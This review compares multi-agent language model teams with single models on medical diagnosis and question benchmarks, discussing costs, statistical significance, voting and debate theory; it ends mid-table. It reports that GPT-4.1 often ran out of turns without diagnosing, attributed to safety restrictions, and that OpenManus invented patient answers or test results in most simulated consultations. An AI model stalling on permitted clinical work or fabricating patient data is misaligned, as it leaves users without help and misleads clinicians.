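The team came first with all seven models. This would be unlikely if it had no advantage, although the results are not fully independent because the models were tested on largely the same patients. The team's lead over zero-shot chain of thought was statistically significant for Llama, MedReason and GPT-5 mini, but its lead over the best single-model method was not significant for any model. The test sets had only 80 to 100 cases each, or about 50 for the two largest models, so a real gain of four or five points could easily have failed to reach significance.

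GPT-5 mini gained more over its best single-model method than any other model did, even though it is a reasoning model from August 2025, the kind that teams are supposed to help least. *MDAgents* also did well with GPT-5 mini, at 58.1%, so much of the gain may not depend on editing the case.

The team had no medical knowledge that the single model lacked, but it used far more computation than the vote among three answers. Every edit produces a new case for the model to diagnose, and several specialists make edits for each of three diagnoses.

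You and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using Llama and 30 of the case reports. Without the edits, accuracy fell from 43.3% (13 cases) to 23.3% (seven cases). But the complete system had scored only 22.7% on the 100 case reports in the main test, so the 30 cases were unusually favourable to it, and the size of the drop does not reliably show how much the edits contribute.

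On the general emergency patients, five worked examples sometimes helped more than a team. The correct answers in that set are often broad, such as "fever, unspecified", and the examples show the model how specific to be. The small MedGemma model got 26.7% right with examples and chain of thought, compared with 22.5% as a team. GPT-5 mini reached 26.7% only with the full team.

Two physicians, both co-authors of the paper, compared 12 pairs of written explanations without knowing which method had produced each one. They trusted the team's explanation more in two thirds of their judgments and the zero-shot chain-of-thought explanation more in one sixth, but they agreed with each other on only half of the pairs. The difference in trust may matter to a doctor deciding whether to follow the advice.

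### A team that can go back a step

MedChain is a benchmark that follows each patient through five stages: referral to a department, choice of tests, examination, diagnosis and treatment. A mistake at one stage carries over to the next. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with a team of agents designed for it, which scored 0.520. Chain of thought scored 0.419, and a general-purpose team scored 0.408.

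In *Clinical Agents* (March 2026), Ge, Hu and colleagues reported a higher score than that team's on the same benchmark, with every method using GPT-5.2. Their manager agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in programs that play Go. The manager simulates what might follow from each promising next step, then takes the step with the best average outcome. A step counts as good if it fills a gap in the evidence or makes the model more confident in its leading diagnosis. If important evidence is missing, the manager goes back to an earlier stage to look for it.

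The system also has two memories. A working memory tracks the patient's findings and the current hypotheses. An "experience memory" holds clinical guidelines and old cases, which came from the part of MedChain that the researchers did not use for testing. The table gives the average score over all stages and the score for diagnosis alone.

| Method, all with GPT-5.2 | All stages | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
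| Fixed sequence of prompts | 0.452 | 0.575 |
| Chain of thought with examples | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| *MedAgents* | 0.455 | 0.544 |
| *MDAgents* | 0.459 | 0.576 |
| MedChain's own team | 0.488 | 0.586 |
| New team without the experience memory | 0.496 | 0.591 |
| Complete new team | 0.511 | 0.598 |

The old cases gave the team an advantage over chain of thought, because they come from the same source as the test cases and can show which departments, tests and treatments the answer key tends to list. But the team was still 0.035 ahead of chain of thought without them, so most of its lead came from the manager and the working memory.

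The complete team diagnosed only slightly better than chain of thought, averaging 2.99 against 2.88 when a model judge scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 (the researchers divided these scores by five). The largest gain was in choosing tests, where the score rose from 0.389 to 0.482. Ge and colleagues also report that when the first hypothesis was wrong, the system eventually reached the right diagnosis 64% of the time. Not all of that can be credited to the team, because a single model would also correct many of its early guesses once it had the test results.

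Unlike most designers, Ge and colleagues checked whether extra computation could explain their gain. They ran the fixed sequence of prompts seven times and took a majority vote, which scored only 0.458 and used about 105,000 tokens per case. Their team of agents used about 23,000. This is good evidence that sampling more answers would not have closed the gap. However, the team's token count is surprisingly low, at only about one and a half times that of a single run of the fixed sequence, because the manager is supposed to simulate several continuations at every step.

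On four sets of single questions, the team averaged 0.805 and MedChain's own team 0.799, a difference that was not significant (p > 0.05). Ge and colleagues explain that such questions rarely give the manager a reason to go back. On MedDG, a set of long conversations between doctors and patients, the gains were significant. The F1 for medical terms, which measures how well the terms in the system's replies match those in the real doctor's, rose from about 16.9% to 20.7%. These gains are weak evidence that the team would diagnose those patients better, because MedDG tests whether the system replies as the doctor did, and the experience memory could retrieve similar conversations to copy from.

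### A Gemini team graded by GPT-5.4

*MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, May 2026) reports a score of 0.627 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 0.481 for GPT-5.4 alone. This OpenAI benchmark has 525 tasks taken from doctors' conversations with a chatbot. Fewer than half are consultations about patients, and the rest involve writing or research. A model grades each answer against a list of points that a good answer should contain.

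Cruz and Rey-Blanco's team of agents begins with an intake agent that has 14 tools, including literature searches, a medical calculator and a drug safety check. A router then sends the case to a specialist in digestive diseases, eyes or the nervous system, or to a generalist. Other agents write and check the reply. Cruz and Rey-Blanco both work for TietAI, the company that develops the system.

The comparison with 0.481 has two problems. First, the team runs on Google's Gemini models, while GPT-5.4 only graded its answers. A better baseline is Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, which scored 0.438 in OpenAI's tests.

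The other problem is that the systems received only part of some conversations. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the doctor sends a follow-up message, but the standard test script passes on only the last message. A doctor might ask about the FODMAP diet, which restricts certain carbohydrates, and then ask for a table of permitted foods, which the model has to write without knowing which diet it is for. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the whole conversation, their score rose from 0.522 to 0.585.

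They could not find out which method OpenAI had used. If OpenAI passed on only the last message, GPT-5.4's score of 0.481 is too low. A similar rise would bring it to about 0.54 and reduce the team's lead from 15 points to about eight. If OpenAI passed on everything, the lead needs no such correction.

The paper also contains a more useful comparison, because all of its tests before version 1.0.50 had called only the intake agent:

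| System, graded by GPT-5.4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, tested by OpenAI | 0.438 |
| Intake agent with tools, last message only | 0.522 |
| Intake agent with tools, whole conversation | 0.578–0.585 |
| Full team | 0.617 |
| Full team with shorter answers | 0.627 |

A single agent with tools and the whole conversation therefore gained about 14 of the 19 points between Gemini alone and the final system. The full team added three or four more, some of which may come from better search instructions introduced at the same time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, there was practically no difference between the intake agent (0.674) and the full team (0.677). Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit the specialist router with 3.1 points, but by their own account the router did not run in the versions they used to measure that gain.

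The last point of the gain came from limiting the length of the answers, which any single model could also do. HealthBench Professional subtracts 0.0000294 for every character beyond 2,000, and the average answer shrank by about 1,600 characters. That should have reduced the penalty by up to 0.047, but the score rose by only 0.011, so the shorter answers probably lost some content that earned credit.

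### Yesterday's winners as today's baselines

*MedAgents* and *MDAgents* each beat existing methods in their designers' tests. The next table shows how they performed when other researchers used them as baselines. The first row comes from Peng and colleagues, the second from Ge and colleagues, and the rest from You and colleagues. The chain-of-thought prompts included worked examples in every row except the first.

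| Backbone model | Chain of thought | *MedAgents* | *MDAgents* | The researchers' own team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (F1) | 49.5 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (average score) | 46.1 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (accuracy) | 34.1 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (accuracy) | 51.1 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 mini (accuracy) | 52.0 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |

*MedAgents* scored below chain of thought in all five rows, and *MDAgents* in three. With You and colleagues' other four models, each of the two teams beat chain of thought once. MedChain's own team declined less. Its lead over chain of thought fell from 0.101 in its designers' tests to 0.027 in Ge and colleagues', though the model and the selection of cases had also changed.

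One innocent explanation is that the older teams were designed for exam questions and weaker models, so they may add less when cases are longer or the underlying model is better. But designers also spend months tuning their own system to a task and seldom do the same for someone else's. The new teams in the last column may do no better once they become baselines. Tests by groups with no system of their own avoid this problem.

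### Twenty studies, all favourable

Cruz and Rey-Blanco support their case for teams with a review in which every medical agent system beat its baseline, by a median of 53 percentage points. For that review, *AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2025) searched three databases for peer-reviewed studies from October 2022 to August 2025 and found 20 that compared an agent system with a plain language model. The improvements ranged from small to more than 60 points.

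The median gain of 53 points comes from studies of single agents that could call tools, such as a calculator or a database, and does not apply to teams. A gain of this size is believable because a model asked to compute a risk score or look up a record may fail almost every time without the right tool. The result supports giving models tools, as do the results for the intake agent in *MDIA*, but an agent can use tools without being part of a team.

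All 20 results favoured the agents, which may also reflect which studies get published. If one comparison in ten went against the agents and journals published everything, all 20 would favour them about 12% of the time. If one in five went against them, this would happen about 1% of the time. The pattern is less suspicious for tools, where the true effect may be large enough for every study to detect. Teams probably improve results by only a few points, and with a gain that small, studies of a few hundred cases should sometimes find a loss. Bedi and colleagues tested many teams instead of promoting one design, and their results were not so one-sided.

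Selection for positive results can begin during development, long before a paper is submitted. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, unusually, list the changes that failed. One new rule for handling short requests raised the score by 3.4 points in a trial with 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 points on all 525. Replacing the underlying model appeared to raise the score by 3.1 points after 128 cases but ended up lowering it by 1.7. They now test every change on the full set before adopting it, but a group able to run only the first 50 cases could have published the new rule as an improvement.

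## Independent benchmarks, reasoning models and cost

Several groups have tested existing teams of medical agents, usually giving every method the same questions. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) describes the results of earlier medical comparisons of teams with strong single models as mixed. The independent tests also show more clearly than the designers' own papers how many tokens and how much time and money a team uses.

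### Four kinds of medical work

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared teams and single models with conventional programs, which are older, smaller and trained for a single task. It covered question answering, plain-language summaries, predictions from hospital records, and data analysis. The experiments ran in April and May 2025 and mostly used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

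The question-answering tests used 200 questions sampled from each of four standard sets. MedQA consists of exam questions, and PubMedQA asks for a yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract. The other two sets contain yes-or-no questions about pathology and radiology images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA | Pathology images | Radiology images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
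| Direct answer | 77.5 | 80.6 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Chain of thought | 87.3 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 89.9 | 83.4 | 74.5 | 69.6 |
| *MedAgents* | 85.3 | 83.9 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| ColaCare (team) | 84.7 | 83.5 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| *MDAgents* | 78.8 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 67.9 |
| ReConcile (team) | 78.0 | 77.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 |
| Best conventional program | 36.6 | 70.4 | 91.4 | 89.1 |

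On exam questions, a vote among about five chains of thought beat the best team by nearly five points, or about nine questions. On research abstracts, the best team and the vote differed by one question. The teams did best on radiology images, where *MedAgents* got about 15 more questions right than the vote. But a conventional program trained on such images scored 12 points higher than *MedAgents*, so a hospital would have little reason to use either the team or the vote.

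The order changed when the PubMedQA questions required a written conclusion. A model judge scored direct answers 91.2 out of 100, chain of thought 83.6, and the four teams between 62.5 and 81.7. The direct prompt asked for a concise answer and the judge was instructed to penalise wordiness, which probably explains part of the gap.

To write plain-language summaries, Zhu and colleagues built a team of seven agents, including one that looked for helpful metaphors. The team scored slightly below the best single-model prompt on all five sets of texts. Both measures are based on similarity to a reference summary, so they might not reflect an improvement that a patient would notice.

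The models and teams predicted which patients would die in hospital or be readmitted. Zhu and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a program gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 50%. On intensive-care deaths, DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 76.9% when prompted to analyze step by step, and three teams built mainly on it scored 77.8% to 82.9%. Two stronger single models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, scored higher than all three teams, at 84.0% and 86.0%. Since only 17 of the 200 patients died, differences of a few points are uncertain.

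A conventional program called AdaCare scored 94.3%. One of the benchmark's researchers had helped design it, but ordinary neural networks also scored above 92%. These programs had been trained on data from 8,750 earlier patients, and the language models had not.

The agent systems had their clearest win in data analysis. The 100 tasks included cleaning hospital data, drawing charts, building predictive models and writing reports. Two general-purpose agent systems, SmolAgents and OpenManus, each fully completed 40 tasks. The single model completed 27, and a third agent system, Owl, completed 20. However, the single model had to write its program in one attempt, knowing only the names of the data columns, while the agents could run their code and correct it.

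On simple data extraction, the single model did about as well as the two better systems. It failed mostly on longer tasks, such as the 25 that involved building a predictive model. It completed one of these, while the two better systems completed seven each. In ten cases, the single model's main fault was not saving the predictive model. Letting a single model run its own code might have closed much of the gap.

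### 862 questions that most models got wrong

A Yale group built a harder test of medical questions to compare teams of agents with reasoning models. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) first posted the study, *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, in March 2025 under a slightly different name. The journal *Patterns* published it in July 2026, according to ICT&Health's *Benchmark compares new AI reasoning for clinical decisions* (2026). The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so by then they were already well behind newer ones. Tang had also led the development of *MedAgents*, one of the teams compared.

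The researchers ran a range of models on eight existing sets of multiple-choice questions. They kept questions that fewer than half of the models answered correctly, then sampled up to 100 from each of nine groups. To look for memorized questions, they gave models the first half of a question and measured how closely the models reproduced the second half. After four medical students reviewed the questions, the researchers removed 21 that had wrong answer keys (one named the wrong nerve for chewing), lacked necessary information or had no clinical relevance.

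The filter made the test much harder. GPT-4o got 88.2% of all MedQA questions right but only 32.2% of those that remained. The filter also changed what the test measures, because some questions may have been left in for reasons other than difficulty. PubMedQA has three possible answers, so guessing should be right about a third of the time, yet GPT-4o got only 8.8% of the remaining questions right and no model reached 17%. On questions like these, the models must have been misled in the same way, or the answer key must be debatable.

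This puts voting at a disadvantage, because if a model usually chooses the same wrong answer, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Self-consistency scored lower than a single chain of thought with all four models in the next table, although it had raised the score on the unfiltered exam questions that Zhu and colleagues used. Teams that settle disagreements by majority probably have the same problem.

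### Teams and reasoning models on the hard questions

The table gives average accuracy over the nine groups of questions, in percent. The last two models are reasoning models.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 19.7 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 19.4 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 32.3 |
| Several personas played by one model | 20.0 | 27.9 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
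| *MedAgents* | 18.3 | 25.9 | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| *MDAgents* | 17.2 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 |

*MedAgents* scored below chain of thought with every model, and this result is more convincing because one of its designers helped run the test. *MDAgents* scored below chain of thought with three models but 2.2 points above it with o3-mini, a lead of about 19 questions out of 862. The lead may be real because it appeared in eight of the nine groups of questions, but both scores varied by about a point from run to run.

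Shao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models and teams are complementary, and that their benefits add up. They base this mainly on o3-mini's rise from 27.8% with a plain prompt to 35.2% with *MDAgents*. But chain-of-thought prompting without a team produced about 70% of that gain, raising o3-mini to 33.0%.

o3-mini's gain from chain of thought is odd, because a reasoning model should hardly need to be told to reason step by step. More than half of the gain came from one group of questions, MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 15.0% to 40.3% and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 11.2% to 35.7%. Such large jumps in one group may come more from how a program extracted the answers than from better reasoning. If so, the plain-prompt scores, which are the baseline for the claim that the benefits add up, are too low.

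The results on cost are clearer. GPT-4o with various agent methods got 25% to 30% of the questions right, while o3-mini alone got 27.8% and cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much to run. Shao and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to pay for a reasoning model first and consider agents afterwards. Their figures leave out the cost of training the reasoning model, which its developer does not disclose. Shao and colleagues also limited the teams to three roles and standardised the number of rounds, which makes the comparison fairer but may not suit every design.

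AFlow, a program that searches automatically for a good sequence of model calls, was the most successful method with GPT-4o, ahead of all the medical teams. It reached 29.8%, 3.6 points above chain of thought. With GPT-4o-mini, its advantage was only 0.4 points.

A reasoning model can also reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one, much as a team can. In one of the published cases, a patient with diabetes and earlier abdominal surgery had a blocked bowel. DeepSeek-R1 first attributed the blockage to scar tissue from the surgery, which was right. It then considered nerve damage from diabetes and switched to that, although the evidence for it was weaker. GPT-4o and o3-mini both gave the right answer.

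The same habit helped in another case. A man with HIV and tuberculosis became sicker four weeks after starting HIV treatment because his recovering immune system was overreacting to the infection. DeepSeek-R1 considered a relapse and drug resistance, rejected both, and correctly chose to continue his treatment. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly.

Teams did somewhat better with a small model from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *MedMASLab* (2026) compares existing team designs on 11 sets of medical questions, some with images or video. The model averaged 54.1% alone and between 54.3% and 56.8% in seven teams. On DxBench, the set devoted to diagnosis, six of the seven teams beat the single model, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. With a second, weaker model, *MedAgents* scored 1.2 points higher than the single model on DxBench, and *MDAgents* scored 3.3 points lower.

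### A planner with a web browser

In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested OpenManus, one of the systems that had done well at data analysis. OpenManus plans a series of steps and calls tools, such as a web browser and a program that runs code. It has no agents acting as medical specialists, such as cardiologists or nephrologists. The underlying model was Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025.

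The main test was *AgentClinic*, a simulated consultation. The system under test plays the doctor and has up to 20 turns to question a patient, request test results and give a diagnosis. Other models play the patient and supply the results. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of OpenManus on 214 cases based on MedQA exam questions.

| System | Right diagnoses | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
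|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 alone | 110 (51.4%) | 14,576 | 32.2 |
| OpenManus, unmodified | 103 (48.1%) | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| OpenManus with a physician-assistant prompt | 121 (56.5%) | 142,316 | 54.6 |
| The same, encouraged to use tools | 129 (60.3%) | 168,957 | 68.9 |

The unmodified planner used six times as many tokens as Llama 4 alone and got seven fewer cases right. Accuracy rose only after the researchers added a medical prompt with worked examples and then encouraged the system to use its tools. The single model was not given the prompt or the examples, so some of the gain may not depend on the planner.

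The best version's lead of 19 cases was not statistically significant under McNemar's test, for which Liu and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they were comparing many pairs of systems. By the usual threshold, the lead would be significant if the two systems' results differed on fewer than 94 cases, which is plausible. The stricter threshold is still sensible, since the researchers tried three versions and had used 20 MedQA cases to choose the number of planning steps. On 200 cases based on real hospital records, the best version got 56 right and Llama 4 got 42, which was also not a significant difference.

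GPT-4.1 got only 1.4% of the MedQA cases right, but it very often reached the turn limit without giving a diagnosis, and the benchmark counts such cases as unanswered. In a related test with medical images, it left 93% of cases unanswered. Liu and colleagues blame its safety restrictions. The model did not lack medical knowledge, since it scored 28.8% on Shao and colleagues' 862 hard questions, compared with 23.2% for Llama 4. A firm instruction to commit to a diagnosis by the last turn might have raised its *AgentClinic* score a great deal.

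OpenManus also had help with this part of the task, because a separate call to Llama 4 put its replies into the required format. The best version of OpenManus made up patients' answers or test results in 205 of the 214 cases. The same Llama 4 call removed most of these invented facts before they reached the conversation, but some that got through affected the reasoning in 77 cases. The abstract says 89.9% of invented facts were filtered out, but that figure compares what remained in the best version with everything the unmodified version invented. Within the best version, the filter blocked about 83% across the two sets of cases.

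Another single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, had already done as well as the planner. It diagnosed 62.1% of the MedQA cases correctly in the original *AgentClinic* tests. A different model played the patient in those tests, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

On the 862 hard questions, OpenManus got 30.3% right, a significant gain of 7.1 points over Llama 4 (p < 0.001). It used 29,150 tokens per question, compared with 276 for Llama 4. Its lead over GPT-4.1, which used 274 tokens, was 1.5 points and not significant (p = 0.871). OpenManus could also search the web, and both the hard questions and the exam questions behind the consultations are public, so some searches may have found the questions and their answers.

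### The cost of one more correct diagnosis

Token counts are easier to judge when divided by the number of extra patients a system diagnoses correctly. For the *AgentClinic* cases, the calculation is

(168,957 − 14,576) × 214 / (129 − 110) ≈ 1.74 million tokens

for each additional correct diagnosis. On the hard questions, the planner got 261 right and Llama 4 got 200, so the same calculation gives about 408,000 tokens for each additional right answer.

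At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each additional diagnosis would cost $1.74, less than almost any blood test. It would also add about seven minutes of waiting time, spread over 11 patients. Few hospitals would refuse a real gain at that price, but the possibility that the gain is due to chance matters more than the price.

The comparison also has to include other ways to spend the money, such as switching to a stronger model. GPT-4.1 came within 1.5 points of OpenManus on the hard questions and used about a hundredth of the tokens. A hospital that replaced Llama 4 with GPT-4.1 would have got most of the planner's gain on those questions without paying for one.

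Other recent measurements vary widely. In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026), *MedAgents* used about 73,000 tokens and took 38 seconds per medical question. *MDAgents* used a similar number of tokens but took 155 seconds. On glaucoma cases, *MDAgents* used about 165,000 tokens. Much of this token use is repeated reading, since several agents go over all the tool results and discuss them.

Teams can cost less than this. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports that using a team to explain checkup results doubled the cost of answering a patient's question, from 0.95 to 1.93 cents. The team took only 31% longer to answer, because some of the agents worked at the same time. Its answers were also a third longer. Among 22 pairs of answers of similar length, human evaluators preferred the team's answer 13 times on one criterion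 and 11 times on another, which is close to an even split.

The GPT-5.2 team that Ge and colleagues built in *ClinicalAgents* (2026) also cost little, at about 6.6 cents per case. Their majority vote over seven runs cost more than four times as much. Whether a team is wasteful therefore depends on its design and on which single-model method a hospital would otherwise use.

Waiting time can matter more than money when a hospital runs the models on its own computers. A server that handles one case at a time can process 120 cases an hour if each takes 30 seconds, but only 18 if a team of agents takes 200 seconds per case.

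### Training or choosing a better single model

The times in that example come from Cai, Zhang and colleagues' *Occam's Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis* (2026). They wanted a system that primary-care doctors could use without an internet connection, so they ran five open models on a local server and compared them with two teams, one that took a simple vote and one that gave its members different weights. The 915 cases came from DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult journal reports that are a poor guide to a primary-care doctor's usual patients.

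The best single model was GPT-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It put the right diagnosis first in 51.58% of cases, while the weighted team did so in 46.89%, a difference of 43 patients. On a ten-point scale for how well the answers covered the correct diagnosis, the single model scored 4.68 and the team 4.13 (p < 0.001). The team also scored lower for safety. The single model took 30 seconds per case and the voting team took 200.

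Cai and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker models that diluted the strongest one's answers. The weakest of the five scored 2.89 on the ten-point scale. Choosing the best of the five models on the same cases used to compare it with the team gives the single model a slight advantage, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 43 patients. On cases from the same collection, weaker members did not hurt o4-mini's performance in the mixed-company team. There, o4-mini wrote the final list, whereas Cai and colleagues' team combined its members' answers by weight. Weak members may do less harm when the strongest model makes the final decision.

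Developers can also train one model to carry out a work-up. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated clinic, DiagGym, and used it to train a model, DiagAgent. DiagGym is a language model trained on hospital records. It is given the patient's final diagnosis and produces a plausible result for any test DiagAgent orders.

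With the endocarditis patient, DiagAgent might start from the fever and weight loss, order a blood culture, read the simulated result, and then order a heart scan or name the disease. It learns through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more likely in future. DiagAgent earns rewards for reaching the right diagnosis, ordering relevant tests and finishing in few steps. It can therefore learn from thousands of attempts which test to order next, which a model cannot learn from a prompt telling it to act as a cardiologist.

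In complete work-ups on cases from the same hospital database, DiagAgent was 11.2% more accurate than the best of 11 language models and two prompt-based agent systems. On cases from three other sources, it diagnosed 63.84% correctly, compared with 60.12% for Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model from May 2025.

The smaller lead on outside cases suggests that some of DiagAgent's skill was specific to the original records. DiagAgent also had an advantage because it took these tests in the simulated clinic where it had trained. When Qiu and colleagues checked the simulator's results against real records, a model judge found 96.9% of the sequences consistent, but a real patient's results can be more confusing. The training method isn't limited to a single agent, so developers could also use it to train the members of a team.

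### Models from the second half of 2026

All the models that Zhu, Shao, Liu, Cai and their colleagues tested were available by August 2025. Newer models may need less help with planning, or may make better use of tools and other agents' arguments, so the differences between teams and single models could have changed in size and even in direction.

Two benchmarks provide results for single agents running on much newer models. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests models that question a simulated patient and order investigations. Besides the diagnosis, it scores things such as whether the model asked the necessary questions and used the required tools. One small model trained for the task named the right diagnosis in 44% of cases but passed only 10% under the strict scoring rules.

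| Model | Cases passed | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | $1.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5% | $0.02 |

The low pass rates leave plenty of room for a team to help. For example, an agent that only checks whether the doctor agent has asked about medications and allergies might prevent some failures without any additional medical knowledge. A checklist in the single model's prompt might do the same, so a fair test would include both.

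*HealthAgentBench* (2026) has 75 tasks in simulated health-care settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 of them for $136, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $354, or about $44 for each additional task. Running Sonnet twice and having it choose between its attempts would cost about $272 plus the cost of choosing, which is still less than one Opus run.

Researchers can use these prices to plan an equal-cost trial with current models. For the price of running GPT-6 Astra once on a *KlinikeBench* case, they could run Claude Opus 5.5 five times. A trial could use Opus 5.5 to compare a five-call team with five independent attempts followed by a vote, each costing about a dollar per patient.

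## What roles, debate and voting each contribute

A team of five agents makes five attempts at the answer, its members may read each other's arguments, and each may have a job title or a source of information that the others lack. Researchers have tested these features separately, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where votes are easy to count. Few of these experiments involve diagnosis, but they help explain the results of studies that do.

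### When five votes are worth little more than one

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question about a patient. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The vote gains nearly 14 points without any discussion, because the others outvote one or two mistaken agents.

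If all five agents share one answer in 80% of cases and are independent only in the other 20%, the vote helps much less. When they share an answer, it is no better than a single agent, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.837, or about 72.7%. The gain over a single agent falls from 13.7 percentage points to about 2.7.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a general formula for this effect. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, then n agents are worth

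n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent votes. In the example ρ is 0.8, so the five agents are worth about 1.2 votes. A thousand such agents would be worth no more than 1.25.

Agents that run on the same model share its gaps in knowledge. They also read the same text, so a misleading detail is likely to mislead several of them.

Some cases are also harder for the model than others. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on two thirds of cases and 30% of the time on the rest, which again averages 70%. A vote among five agents raises accuracy on the easier cases to 99% but lowers it to 16% on the hard ones, because the model usually answers those wrong. Overall accuracy is 71.5%. With hundreds of votes, nearly every hard case would be wrong, and overall accuracy would fall to about 66.7%, below a single agent's 70%. This is probably why self-consistency did badly on Shao and colleagues' 862 hard questions.

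With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that if agents answer independently, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer, as long as it is the one each agent is most likely to give. A 40% chance is enough if the wrong answers have chances of 30%, 20% and 10%.

### A theory in which debate changes nothing on average

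Choi and colleagues also model debate, treating each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose that for the endocarditis patient, the urn holds seven balls for endocarditis and three for glomerulonephritis, so the agent has a 70% chance of answering correctly. In a debate round, the agent reads five answers, including its own, and adds one ball for each.

On average, 3.5 of the five answers are right. The expected share of right balls after the round is therefore 10.5 out of 15, which is still 70%. If all five answers happen to be right, the share rises to 80%, and if only two are, it falls to 60%. Individual debates drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but the drifts cancel out. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If p(t) is the agent's probability of being right after round t, then

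E[p(t) | everything up to round t − 1] = p(t − 1)

The theorem requires an agent's peers to be, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is. This condition holds when all the agents are identical and each reads all the others' answers. It can fail when each agent reads only some of them.

A more important assumption is that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them. Designers of debates hope that a good argument will persuade more agents than a bad one. The theorem can't refute that hope, because it assumes that arguments don't matter. Agents' beliefs will drift towards the truth if right answers tend to come with better arguments, and away from it if wrong answers merely sound more confident. Choi and colleagues therefore also measured the average accuracy of individual agents after each round of real debates, and found that it stayed roughly flat, as the theory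 predicts.

Under this theory, debate also weakens the vote that follows, because reading the same answers makes the agents more alike and leaves fewer independent opinions. In the urn example, when five agents vote immediately, their vote is right 83.7% of the time. If they read each other's answers and then vote again, their vote is right 82.6% of the time, although each agent is still right 70% of the time.

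A discussion is more accurate than a vote only if it corrects more wrong majorities than it overturns right ones. If the first vote is right in 84 of 100 cases, the discussion must be more than five times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one.

### Debate against a vote

In an early test, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023, *Should we be going MAD?*) tried each method with several settings on three sets of medical questions, using GPT-3.5, then a cheap and common model. On MedQA, the best result was 64% for the debate method of Du and colleagues and 60% for self-consistency. Medprompt, which combines worked examples, shuffled answer options and a vote, reached 65% without debate. On clinical questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, self-consistency scored 78% and Du and colleagues' debate method scored 73%.

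When Smit and colleagues instead chose each method's settings on the other two medical sets, self-consistency and Medprompt performed best. They concluded that debate might be harder to tune rather than inherently worse.

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from that of debate more directly. Five copies of a small model answered each question, and the researchers compared a vote on these first answers with a vote taken after the copies discussed them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU's professional medicine questions.

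| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 78.7 | 74.4 |
| Vote among five, no debate | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| Two debate rounds, then a vote | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| Five debate rounds, then a vote | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| Five rounds through a central agent | 81.3 | 58.5 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 272 questions. On a set that size, with Qwen, two rounds of debate got three more questions right than the vote, and with Llama they got nine fewer. Two rounds also took 15 model calls per question, compared with five for the vote. With Llama, more discussion lowered accuracy, especially when one agent combined everyone's answers after each round.

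Across the study's seven question sets, the vote with Qwen averaged 76.9% and the best debate 73.8%. That gap came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two were nearly equal.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) ran a much larger comparison with 23 open models, most of them small. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the baseline was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives the average percentage of right answers. In the last column, each debating agent also had a distinct personality.

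| Questions | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine | Debate with personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
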